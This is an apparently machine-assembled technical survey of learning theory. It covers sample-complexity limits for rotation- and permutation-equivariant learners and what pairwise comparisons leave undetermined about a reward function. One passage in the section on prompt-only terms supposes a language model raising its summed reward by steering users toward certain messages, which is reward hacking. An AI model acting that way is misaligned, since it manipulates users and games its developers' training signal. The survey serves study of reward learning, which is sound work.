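These results are also stronger than Ng's because a single task, the comparison of squares, is hard for every rotation-equivariant learner. Ng's argument finds a hard task for each learner, so a developer might hope to make that task easy by changing the learning rate or momentum. Li and colleagues also tested a version of the comparison on CIFAR-10 photographs, asking whether the first colour channel had a larger sum of squares than the second. Convolutional networks consistently beat fully connected ones there too, even though photographs are very different from Gaussian noise.

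### What remains when only permutations are left

Switching from stochastic gradient descent to Adam removes the rotation bounds, but permutation equivariance can also increase the number of examples a learner needs. In one task, each image is a ring of d pixels, all black except for two white ones. The learner has to distinguish images where the white pixels are neighbours from images where a single black pixel separates them, and each kind makes up half of the images. Li and colleagues prove that any permutation-equivariant learner needs at least d/10 examples to bring its expected error down to 1/4.

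Suppose the white pixels of a test image are at positions 7 and 8. Swapping pixels 8 and 9 puts the white pixels at positions 7 and 9, which changes the correct label. The swap has no effect on a training image whose white pixels are far enough away. Each training image can interfere with this argument at no more than five starting positions, so d/10 training images leave at least half of the starting positions unaffected. The basic lemma applies at those positions, and the learner does no better there than random guessing.

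With 1,000 pixels, the permutation-equivariant learner needs at least 100 examples. A small convolutional network needs only one example of each kind, and 11 random examples include both kinds with a probability of more than 99.9%. The permutation-equivariant learner has no built-in information about which pixels are adjacent, so it must learn that from the labels. If a reward model received its features as an unordered list, it would likewise have to learn from feedback which features belong together.

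*Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Wang and Wu, 2024) separates the effects of locality and weight sharing by adding a locally connected network to the comparison. This network processes small patches, as a convolutional network does, but uses separate weights for each patch. Its training is equivariant under permutations within patches, a much smaller group than the group of all rotations. Wang and Wu attribute the differences in sample complexity to the sizes of these groups.

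*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) compares the same three networks on a task closer to real vision. An image has k patches of d numbers each. One randomly chosen patch contains a fixed pattern or its negative, all patches contain noise, and the label is the pattern's sign. The table shows how the number of examples needed grows in each study, with the noise level fixed and minor logarithmic factors left out.

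| Network | Wang and Wu, with inputs of size 4d | Lahoti and colleagues, with k patches of size d |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | At least d² | At least k²d |
| Locally connected | At least d, and d is enough | At least kd, and k(k + d) is enough |
| Convolutional | (log d)² is enough | k + d is enough |

For 10 patches of 100 numbers, the expressions in the last column come to 10,000 for the fully connected network, between 1,000 and 1,100 for the locally connected one, and 110 for the convolutional one. These are growth rates with unknown constants, so only their ratios mean much. Lahoti and colleagues attribute one of the two factors of k in the first row to the fully connected network having to find out where the patches are, and the other to its having to learn the pattern separately in each patch.

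### When there are more examples than features

Warmuth and Vishwanathan showed that when the target is a single feature of the Hadamard table and the labels have no noise, learners that combine the examples linearly have an error of at least 1 − k/d after seeing k of the d rows. Warmuth and colleagues extend this bound to all rotation-invariant learners, including networks of any depth with a fully connected first layer. The bound falls to zero once the learner has seen all d rows.

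The proof multiplies each row and its label by a random sign. For every pattern of signs, some rotation turns the signed rows into the same fixed set of perpendicular vectors. The learner must perform equally well on the rotated problem, where the inputs carry no information about the signs. The unseen labels are then random, and the best guess for each is zero, which gives a loss of 1. With 1,000 features, the bound is still 0.1 after 900 examples. After 1,000 it is zero, and ordinary linear regression finds the target exactly.

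But human judgements are noisy, and *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* shows that noise keeps the bound above zero however many examples there are. The proof uses a general theorem about symmetrised problems. Suppose the distribution of inputs is rotationally symmetric. A rotation-invariant learner then has the same expected loss on every rotated version of a problem, so its expected loss on the original equals its average over random rotations. No learner can have a lower average than the optimal Bayesian learner, whose prior treats all rotations as equally likely and which updates correctly on the data. The Bayesian learner's average loss is therefore a lower bound for every rotation-invariant learner on the original problem. The same argument works for other groups if the inputs have the matching symmetry.

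To get a number from the theorem, let the inputs be the rows of a randomly rotated table of d perpendicular vectors, and let the learner see the whole table m times. The target is the first feature, and each label contains fresh Gaussian noise of variance σ². For any rotation-invariant learner, the expected squared error, beyond the noise that no one can predict, is at least

((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m).

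The second factor comes from a short calculation. Least squares averages the noise over the m repetitions and has an error of σ²/m. Shrinking all its weights by the factor m/(m + σ²) loses some signal but removes more noise, which lowers the error to σ²/(σ² + m). If the target is equally likely to point in any direction, no method can do much better than this, and the factor (d − 1)/d accounts for the small gain that is still possible.

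With σ² = 1 and 1,000 features, the bound is 0.4995 for m = 1 (1,000 examples) and 0.0999 for m = 9 (9,000 examples). Always predicting zero, which requires no data, gives an error of 1. So even with nine examples per feature, a rotation-invariant learner still has about a tenth of that error.

A learner that favours individual coordinates can do much better. The paper analyses an approximate form of the exponentiated gradient method, a relative of Winnow in which larger weights change faster. With 1,024 features, σ² = 1 and m = 98, its error is at most about 0.0012 with 99% probability, while the lower bound for rotation-invariant learners is about 0.0101. The gap in simulations was considerably wider than these bounds guarantee. Ordinary gradient descent can get the same advantage if each first-layer weight is a product of two trainable numbers, as in the "spindly" network named in the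 earlier paper's title.

The advantage depends on stopping training at the right moment. All these methods reach the same least-squares solution if training runs long enough, since they minimise the same loss. Exponentiated gradient passes very close to the sparse target on the way and fits the noise only near the end. Gradient descent learns the signal and the noise at the same rate. AdaGrad, which also lacks rotation symmetry, curves away from the sparse target and fits the noise first. Breaking a symmetry therefore helps only if the learner's new bias suits the target.

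### Bounds on computation

A learner can have enough examples to determine the target and still be unable to find it in a reasonable time. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove bounds of this kind for equivariant gradient descent. They measure how varied an orbit is by a quantity called the G-alignment,

C = max over h of E_g[(E_x[f(gx)h(x)])²],

where f is the target, g is a random member of the group G, x is a random input, and h is any function whose mean square is 1. The inner average is the correlation between h and one transformed copy of the target. C is large if a single function h correlates well with most copies, and close to zero if no function does.

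Gradient descent on squared error learns about the target through correlations between the labels and functions of the input. If C is tiny, those correlations are close to zero for nearly every member of the orbit, and a little noise in the gradient hides them. Let T be the number of steps, η the step size, R a cap on the size of the gradients and τ the size of the noise. If the group leaves the input distribution unchanged, the probability that training improves on a constant prediction of zero by more than ε is at most

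(ηR/2τ)√(TC) + C/ε.

Suppose there are 100 inputs, each +1 or −1, and the target is the product of a particular 10 of them. Under permutations and sign flips, C is one divided by the number of ways to choose 10 inputs from 100, or about 1 in 17 trillion. If ηR/2τ is 1, the chance of any appreciable improvement after a billion steps is less than 1%. Yet 44 bits are enough to specify which 10 inputs matter. With noise-free labels, a standard method for solving linear equations modulo 2 would find them from little more than 100 examples.

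For a learner that relies on averaged gradients, a bound on computation can also become a bound on data. Estimating an average to within τ takes on the order of 1/τ² examples. The typical correlation in this problem is about 1 in 4 million, so measuring it takes trillions of examples. The labels contain the information needed to find the answer, but the learner uses them too inefficiently to find it.

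Some targets of this type are easier because they can be learned in stages. For the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ among d inputs, a learner can find x₁ from the first term, which makes x₂ easier to find, and then x₃. The target x₁x₂x₃ lacks these simpler terms, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that permutation-equivariant gradient descent with fixed noise and step size then needs a number of steps that grows at least as d³. A symmetric learner could face the same difficulty if people objected to a response only when three features occurred in a certain combination and no feature mattered alone.

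The second main result covers ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with no noise added to the gradients. The target is the sum of d inputs, each +1 or −1, reduced modulo 8, and the labels contain Gaussian noise. Although a one-line program can compute this function, a fully connected network with symmetric random starting weights cannot learn it to high accuracy in polynomial time if learning parities with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is as hard as cryptographers assume.

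The network's equivariance under sign flips links the two problems. If the network can learn the sum, it can also learn the sum after someone has secretly reversed the signs of some inputs. Reversing the inputs in a set S changes the sum by −2 times their total. Modulo 8, this change has one of two values, depending on whether an even or an odd number of the inputs in S equal −1. A network that predicts the altered sum can therefore be used to compute that parity for a hidden set S, which cryptographers believe is hard. The difficulty comes from the sum's orbit, the set of all its sign-flipped versions, because the learner treats every pattern of signs alike even though the designer wanted only the plain sum.

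Symmetry does not explain every such failure. Permuting the d inputs leaves their product unchanged, and flipping their signs changes at most the product's sign. The product's orbit therefore has only two members, and the alignment bound does not rule out learning it. Stochastic gradient descent from Gaussian weights still fails to learn the product in experiments that Abbe and Boix-Adserà cite. They show that a different random initialisation, in which many first-layer weights start at zero, makes it learnable.

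### Building in a symmetry of the target

A developer who knows that certain changes to the input leave the intended function's output unchanged can use an architecture with the same property. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (Kiani, Le and colleagues, 2024) found that this does not, in general, make learning by gradient descent efficient. The analysis uses statistical queries, in which a learner chooses a function of the inputs and labels and receives its average to within a tolerance τ. Gradients are averages of this kind.

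Suppose a learner must be able to learn every yes-or-no function of n bits that is unchanged by a group of |G| transformations. It needs at least 2^(n−1)τ²/|G| queries, so knowing the symmetry reduces this bound by at most a factor of |G|. For 100 bits and the group of cyclic shifts, the factor is 100, and with τ = 0.1 the bound is still more than 10^25 queries. If the group contains all permutations of the bits, however, the function can depend only on how many bits are 1, and the bound that Kiani and colleagues derive grows only as the square root of n.

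They also prove exponential bounds for graph neural networks, whose outputs stay the same when the nodes of a graph are renumbered. Even a network with a single round of communication between neighbouring nodes can represent a family of functions that is exponentially hard to learn. These bounds apply to whole classes of functions, and a particular target may be easy to learn. Still, a symmetry specifies only what a target ignores, so a developer who builds in that a judgement should not depend on a user's name must still determine how it should depend on everything else.

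A built-in symmetry can also throw away useful information. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of handwritten digits, where a 6 and a 9 look much alike once the learner ignores orientation. In the paper's analysis of regression, training on transformed copies of the data can increase the error even when the target is invariant under the group, because it prevents the learner from using a non-invariant feature that correlates strongly with an invariant one. In the paper's experiments, equivariant methods still helped on some datasets with a strong preferred orientation but not on others, particularly when the orientation predicted the label.

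### What the bounds assume

All the bounds on equivariant learners apply only when the target lacks some of the learner's symmetry. Rotations do not change the squared length of the input, for example, so that target's orbit has one member and rotation equivariance does not make it harder to learn. Intended values are unlikely to have this kind of symmetry in the features a developer measures, since features such as truthfulness and flattery are not interchangeable.

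Most of the bounds also need inputs whose distribution has the learner's symmetry, because otherwise the inputs may reveal the target. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* gives a counterexample in which the first feature is the target and varies twice as much as the others. A learner that always uses the direction of greatest variation as its weight vector is rotation-invariant, and it finds this target without using any labels. Something similar would happen in a reward model's data if the feature people cared about were also the one on which responses differed most.

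Real data often lack the required symmetry. Lawrence and colleagues measure how far a dataset is from symmetric by training a small network to tell original data points from randomly transformed ones. If the distribution is symmetric, the network can do no better than 50% accuracy. If every object always appears in the same one of four possible orientations, the best possible accuracy is 87.5%. They found that several standard datasets of molecules, materials and three-dimensional shapes were far from symmetric under rotation.

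An asymmetry in the data helps only if the learner uses it, and standard training may not. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* reports a test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing whose pixels are far from rotationally symmetric. A fully connected network and a spindly one both classified 85% of test images correctly. Adding enough pure noise pixels to double the number of inputs left the spindly network at 85%, but the fully connected network fell to 71% and gave the noise pixels weights almost as large as those of the image pixels. This is one experiment with one kind of distraction, but it suggests that the tendency the theorems describe persists outside their assumptions.

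Some of the proofs do not need the assumption. The examples with a single nonzero coordinate and with two white pixels rely on the basic lemma, which does not require it. Lahoti and colleagues prove their bounds for images in which the pattern always lies within one of the fixed patches, a distribution that is not rotationally symmetric.

Finally, the learner's own symmetry must be exact, and a developer can remove it by changing the starting weights, though that alone may achieve little. Warmuth and colleagues study fully connected networks with two layers and no nonlinear steps, trained by gradient descent from any starting weights. On the Hadamard table, their average error over the d possible single-feature targets is at least 1 − (2k + 1)/d after k examples. With 1,000 features and 100 examples, this bound is about 0.8. Particular starting weights may favour some of the targets, but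 not most of them at once.

Useful starting weights must therefore contain information about the target. Developers of reward models usually get this information by starting from a pretrained language model instead of Gaussian noise, so the theorems apply directly only to parts that still begin at random, such as a new output layer on top of frozen features.

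## What comparisons leave open about a reward function however many are collected

Two reward functions that lead raters to give the same answers produce the same data, so no learner can distinguish them from that data alone. This invariance is in the feedback, so a developer can't remove it by changing the learner, as they could with a symmetry of the learner itself.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which reward functions several kinds of feedback cannot distinguish, and which uses of a reward function this ambiguity affects.

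### When a data source is enough for a use

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent takes an action a in a state s, and the environment moves it to a state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. The reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. The return of a trajectory (a whole sequence of steps) is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t for some discount rate γ below 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

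Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f from reward functions to data. If R is the true reward function, f(R) is everything a learner would find out from unlimited data, such as the probability of each answer to each comparison. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are in the same class when f(R₁) = f(R₂). With unlimited data, a sensible learner arrives at a reward function in the same class as R, but the data do not determine which one.

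A use of the reward function is also a function, g, such as one that takes a reward function to its set of optimal policies. The data source f is sufficient for that use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), so that every reward function in a class gives the same result. Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ g and call f "no more ambiguous than" g. The same order ranks data sources. For instance, a list of returns is no more ambiguous than a ranking of trajectories, because the ranking can be computed from the returns. Anything computed from f(R) is at least as ambiguous as f, so a larger network or a better training method cannot recover a distinction that the comparisons lack.

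### Three ways to change a reward function

Potential shaping replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of the state that equals zero at terminal states, the states in which an episode ends. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it, and the discount makes these two amounts cancel. Over n steps the return changes by γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀), and over a complete trajectory only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount depends on where the agent started and not on what it did, so the optimal policies stay the same.

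Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. It also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. For example, if an action succeeds half the time, rewards of 4 for success and 0 for failure average 2, and so do rewards of −96 for success and 100 for failure. Every policy therefore has the same expected return under both reward functions, and an expert giving demonstrations would choose the same actions. But a rater comparing a success with a failure would prefer the success under the first reward function and the failure under the second.

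### What trajectory comparisons determine

The theorems on comparisons assume that raters judge trajectories by their returns. Noisy raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, with returns as the scores and a known noise level. Noiseless raters always choose the trajectory with the higher return. The table lists what each kind of feedback leaves open about the reward function, given unlimited comparisons of every pair. A fragment is any finite stretch of a trajectory, and a complete trajectory begins in one of the environment's starting states.

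| Feedback | Changes to the reward function that it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling; rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, other changes that preserve the order of the rewards and keep zero at zero |
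| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; positive scaling; rewards for unreachable steps; possibly more |
| Noiseless comparisons of gambles over complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state; positive scaling; rewards for unreachable steps |

Noisy comparisons of fragments determine almost everything about the reward function because they include very unusual ones, such as a single step against an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If raters prefer the step 73% of the time, its reward must be 1. Comparisons of complete trajectories do not reveal the reward of a single step in this way, since raters see only the totals and not how the reward was spread across steps. The potential must be the same at every starting state. Otherwise, the change in return, −Φ(s₀), would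 affect comparisons between trajectories with different starts.

The table also implies that noisy raters can be more informative than perfect ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who picks the better trajectory 73% of the time reveals a gap of 1, and one who picks it 88% of the time reveals a gap of 2. A perfect rater picks the better one every time, so their choices don't show the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data.

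Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example in which the best action depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which comparisons leave out. An agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0 or a gamble that is equally likely to win r or lose 10. If r is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and is the better choice, but if r is 9, it is worth −0.5 and the safe action is better. A perfect rater ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so no number of comparisons between these outcomes shows which action is right.

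In principle, noisy answers could distinguish the two cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater would wrongly prefer safety to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if r is 11, and about once in 8,100 if r is 9. Estimating error rates this low would take very many labels. A perfect rater who compared the gamble itself with the safe action would distinguish the cases with one answer, which is why the table has a separate row for gambles.

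A fixed segment length can cause the same problem even without randomness. Suppose an agent can leave a building by an exit with a reward of -10 or by a two-step detour. Perfect comparisons of single steps show only that each detour step has a higher reward than the exit. If each step has a reward of -4, the detour totals -8 and is better, but if each has a reward of -6, the detour totals -12 and the exit is better.

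### Adding a constant to every step

In many experiments, raters compare short segments of equal length. The usual model of their choices applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the two segments' partial returns, where a partial return is the sum of the rewards within a segment. Knox and colleagues prove that in tasks whose episodes can vary in length, such comparisons may fail to determine the optimal policy even when the answers are noisy and unlimited in number.

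An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, where the episode ends. Rewards are undiscounted, and each step gives −1 on white road and −2 on brick. A three-step segment entirely on white road has a partial return of −3, and one with a single brick step has −4. The gap is 1, so a rater prefers the first with a probability of 0.73. Adding 2 to the reward of every step changes the partial returns to 3 and 2, but the gap and the probability stay the same. This holds for any two segments of equal length n, because the addition raises both partial returns by 2n.

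The optimal behaviour, however, reverses. Suppose the goal is three white steps away. Under the original rewards, going straight there scores −3 and wandering for ten white steps first scores −13, so the agent should finish quickly. After the addition, the direct route scores 3 and the longer one scores 13. Every further white step raises the total, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

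Potential shaping explains why the same constant does no harm in a task that never ends. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −20 in every state adds 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2 to every step, so adding 2 is a case of potential shaping and preserves the optimal policies. When an episode can end, the potential at the terminal state has to be zero, and shaping adds 20 to the last step instead of 2. The extra 18 equals the discounted value of the bonuses that the agent gives up by finishing, and a plain constant does not compensate for that loss.

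Comparing segments of different lengths would reveal the constant. One white step scores −1 and two score −2. Adding the constant changes these scores to 1 and 2, which reverses the rater's preference. So the first row of the table can be true even though equal-length comparisons hide the constant. Skalse and colleagues leave the general effect of restricting segment lengths for future work. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that adding segment pairs chosen to reduce the constant-shift problem led to near-optimal behaviour more often. Knox and colleagues found that without a remedy of this kind, learning with the partial-return model performed catastrophically in grid worlds whose episodes could end.

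Comparisons of one-step segments contain no information about the discount rate γ, because each segment has only one reward, which is not discounted. Suppose raters reveal that one step is worth 5 and another is worth 8. An agent that can have the 5 now or the 8 two steps later should wait if γ is 0.9, since the later reward is then worth 6.48, but not if γ is 0.7, when it is worth 3.92. A developer who does not know the raters' discount rate cannot settle which choice is right by collecting more single-step comparisons.

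Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always determine a reward function with the right optimal policies, with or without noise. The segments that raters rank highest are exactly those with zero regret, and these show which actions are optimal in each state. In their experiments, the regret model also predicted human choices better than partial return did, and the policies learned with it tended to perform better. But the regret model assumes that raters can recognise an optimal decision, which is least plausible when they lack expertise in the task.

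### Terms that depend only on the prompt

When a language model answers a single prompt, the prompt x is the starting state and the response y is the only action. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that potential shaping in this setting amounts to adding a term b(x) that depends only on the prompt. The episode ends after the response, so the arrival term γΦ(s′) is zero and only −Φ(x) remains. Raters usually compare responses to the same prompt, so this term can differ from prompt to prompt without changing those comparisons.

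The term b(x) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so it does not change the likelihood of any dataset, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A reward model could add 1,000 to the scores of all responses to one prompt and subtract 1,000 from the scores of all responses to another, and it would fit the comparisons just as well.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that this freedom does not affect the trained language model. They assume the usual training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises departures from a reference model π_ref, with a coefficient β for the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy is

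π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding b(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator by exp(b(x)/β) for every response. It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy does not change. For instance, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model, have rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 1, then the policy chooses the first 73% of the time. With rewards of 1,001 and 1,000 it does the same.

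Rafailov and colleagues' training method depends on this cancellation. Rearranging the formula gives the reward as β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The second term takes a lot of computation, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. The method can therefore fit the language model to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

The prompt-only term matters for other uses of a score. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) considers a system that generates several responses and has to decide whether any is good enough to use. Comparisons show which response is best, but all the responses may be bad. Giving raters an "outside option", which lets them reject all the responses, determines the prompt-only term. A response then scores above zero if raters would choose it over the outside option more than half the time.

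A developer who used scores to rank conversations by how much they needed review would face a similar problem, because the ranking would depend on b(x). Comparisons across prompts might supply the missing information. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) argues that they can if human judgements follow a single reward scale for all prompts, but acknowledges that the reward may vary too irregularly between prompts for one prompt to be informative about another. *ResponseRank* (2025) likewise notes that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons.

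The term could also affect behaviour in multi-turn conversations. Suppose a developer fits a reward model to comparisons of single replies, then trains a language model to maximise the sum of the reward model's scores over a whole conversation. Each reply influences what the user writes next, so the language model could raise its total by steering the user towards messages with a high b(x). Potential shaping would add a compensating term to the preceding reply's score, but nothing in single-turn comparisons would lead the reward model to learn one.

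### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

Leftover ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is often so. If the environment stays the same and the goal is an optimal policy, noisy comparisons of fragments or complete trajectories are sufficient, as are exact returns and demonstrations from several standard models of an expert. Noiseless comparisons of fragments are not sufficient in some environments, as the gamble shows.

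Unlimited noisy comparisons that include every possible pair leave open only differences that an agent in the same environment can ignore. This greatly weakens the claim that the feedback sets the real limit on identifying intended values. Developers may not even need the reward function. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) states its guarantees in terms of the predicted choices, which don't change when a constant is added to the reward.

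The guarantee can fail if the discount rate changes. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left, for a reward of 5 that ends the episode, or right, for a reward of 0 and then 4. With γ = 0.9, the right-hand path is worth 3.6, so left is better. If the state on the right has a potential of 100, the right-hand path gives rewards of 90 and then −96. It is still worth 90 − 86.4 = 3.6, and no comparison of complete trajectories changes. If the developer then plans with γ = 0.8, the right-hand path is worth 90 − 76.8 = 13.2 under the altered reward, and the agent goes right. Under the true reward, that path is worth 3.2, so the agent should still go left.

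A change in the environment's dynamics is especially dangerous for rewards learned from demonstrations. In the earlier example of S′-redistribution, success and failure were equally likely. If success becomes 90% likely in a new environment, the action is worth 3.6 under the true reward and −76.4 under the alternative. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics differ, for any number, some reward function that fits the demonstrations gives the action that expected value.

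Comparisons of observed trajectories are safer in this respect. Noisy comparisons rule out S′-redistribution, and potential shaping preserves optimal policies under any dynamics if the discount rate stays the same. But the comparisons still leave open the rewards of unreachable steps. If a robot's training environment had no stairs, comparing its trajectories there doesn't constrain the reward for going down stairs.

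These examples use extreme rewards, such as −96 for a success, that a learner with a penalty on large weights would be unlikely to choose. The theorems show that the data give no guarantee, but they don't show that a typical learner will fail. The result on dynamics also relies on letting the reward depend on the outcome s′. If the reward depends only on the state and action, S′-redistribution leaves it unchanged.

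Even within one environment, training may depend on more than how the reward ranks responses. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. In the example with two equally likely responses and β = 1, the policy learns to choose the better response 73% of the time if the rewards are 1 and 0, but 95% of the time if they are 3 and 0. Two reward models that rank every pair the same way can therefore produce different language models.

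Their main result concerns developers who try to remove a known bias from a reward model. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can show whether the correction worked, shifted the bias to another feature or made the true reward worse, even if the test includes each response's true reward. In one experiment, they penalised long responses while training a small Llama model. The responses became shorter as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Developers can distinguish the three outcomes by testing on responses from the newly trained model and tracking several features at once.

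### Measuring the ambiguity and reducing it

In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, a source of feedback is either sufficient or insufficient, so it counts as insufficient even if the reward functions compatible with it differ only slightly in their effects. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead measure the worst loss that the ambiguity could cause in a given use. They choose the output that minimizes the largest possible error across all reward functions consistent with the feedback.

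In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, a simulated person has a hidden reward function, and the learner must estimate how strongly she prefers one policy to another. The true value is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, some demonstrations and some comparisons, leave every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. Their method estimates 0.2, the middle of that range, which guarantees an error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback, as most methods do, could give an error of up to 1.64. More feedback would narrow the range here, but some ambiguity would remain however much was collected, and the same calculation applies to both kinds of uncertainty.

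Adding a different kind of feedback can reduce ambiguity that more of the same kind would not. Skalse and colleagues prove that if neither of two data sources is at least as informative as the other, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity than either does alone. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that assigns each response both an average reward and a spread. Pairwise comparisons alone cannot determine both quantities, but they can when combined with labels that rate individual responses against two fixed thresholds.

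For demonstrations, the most useful addition may be a second environment. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features of the state and action. Demonstrations in one environment leave some combinations of the weights undetermined however many are collected, but earlier work had shown that as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve this. Their algorithm cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate, then requests demonstrations where they would add the most information. It learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. After n rounds, its error across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, but in an environment outside that set, some error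 may remain however many rounds are run.

### When the model of the rater is wrong

All of these guarantees assume that the learner knows how the true reward function produces the feedback. Skalse and colleagues list this as a limitation of their 2023 results. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) drops the assumption for demonstrations. Suppose the learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert, one who chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability. If the developer needs only the optimal policy, the real expert may behave quite differently from this model, provided that the expert has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones. But if the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about how noisy the expert is.

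Errors about the environment are more serious. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies the same way. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the dynamics, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed for the distance between the learned reward and the true one. They also show that a slight error in the model of the expert's behaviour can produce a large error in the reward. That proof uses reward functions very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice, so excluding such functions might help.

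These theorems concern demonstrations, but interpreting comparisons also requires a model of the person who makes them. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if raters may overlook differences between responses and fall back on unknown defaults, any reward function can explain any set of comparison probabilities.

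## What stays open when the evaluator's mistakes are unknown

Raters who overlook differences are one case of a more general problem. When a person's mistakes are unknown, a learner must infer both the person's values and their mistakes from the same behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes too late. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated the work, but the same behaviour fits a student who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

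Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions, however much we observe. They argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when many fit, does not settle them either.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so the person's policy is π = p(R). The planner contains all of the person's skills, biases and errors. To set aside the problem of limited data, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows what the person would do in every state. A pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

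Suppose a rater picks a flattering response over an accurate one. If the reward function favours one response or the other, there are four possible planners. The table shows what each would choose.

| Planner | If the reward favours accuracy | If the reward favours flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the higher reward | Accurate | Flattering |
| Picks the lower reward | Flattering | Accurate |
| Always picks the accurate response | Accurate | Accurate |
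| Always picks the flattering response | Flattering | Flattering |

The observed choice matches four of the eight pairs, two in each column. If all eight were equally likely beforehand, the two reward functions are still equally likely afterwards. Suppose instead that a developer believes there is a 90% chance that the rater picks the higher reward and a 10% chance that the rater picks the lower one. Starting from even odds on the two reward functions, the developer ends up 90% confident that the rater values flattery. Seeing the same choice a thousand times leaves that figure at 90%, because it came from the developer's belief about the planner.

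The general theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy.

Every compatible pair (p, R) also has an opposite, (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so someone who competently pursues R behaves the same as someone whose goal is −R but who always acts against it. Reversing both signs twice restores the original pair, so the symmetry group has two members, and the orbit of the intended pair consists of that pair and its opposite. Exchanging them leaves behaviour unchanged, just as adding a constant to every step's reward leaves comparisons between equal-length trajectories unchanged, but the exchange also reverses every preference.

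No policy an AI system could follow gives much protection against this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible. In the example, if rewards run from −1 to 1, the wrong response can lead to a loss of 2. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected loss to 1, and no other policy guarantees a smaller one.

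### Why simplicity may not pick out the intended pair

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They then construct compatible pairs they call degenerate, which nobody would accept as an account of a person's values. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always returns the observed policy, which would imply that the person wants nothing. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, which would imply that the person never makes a mistake. A third negates that reward and uses a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward.

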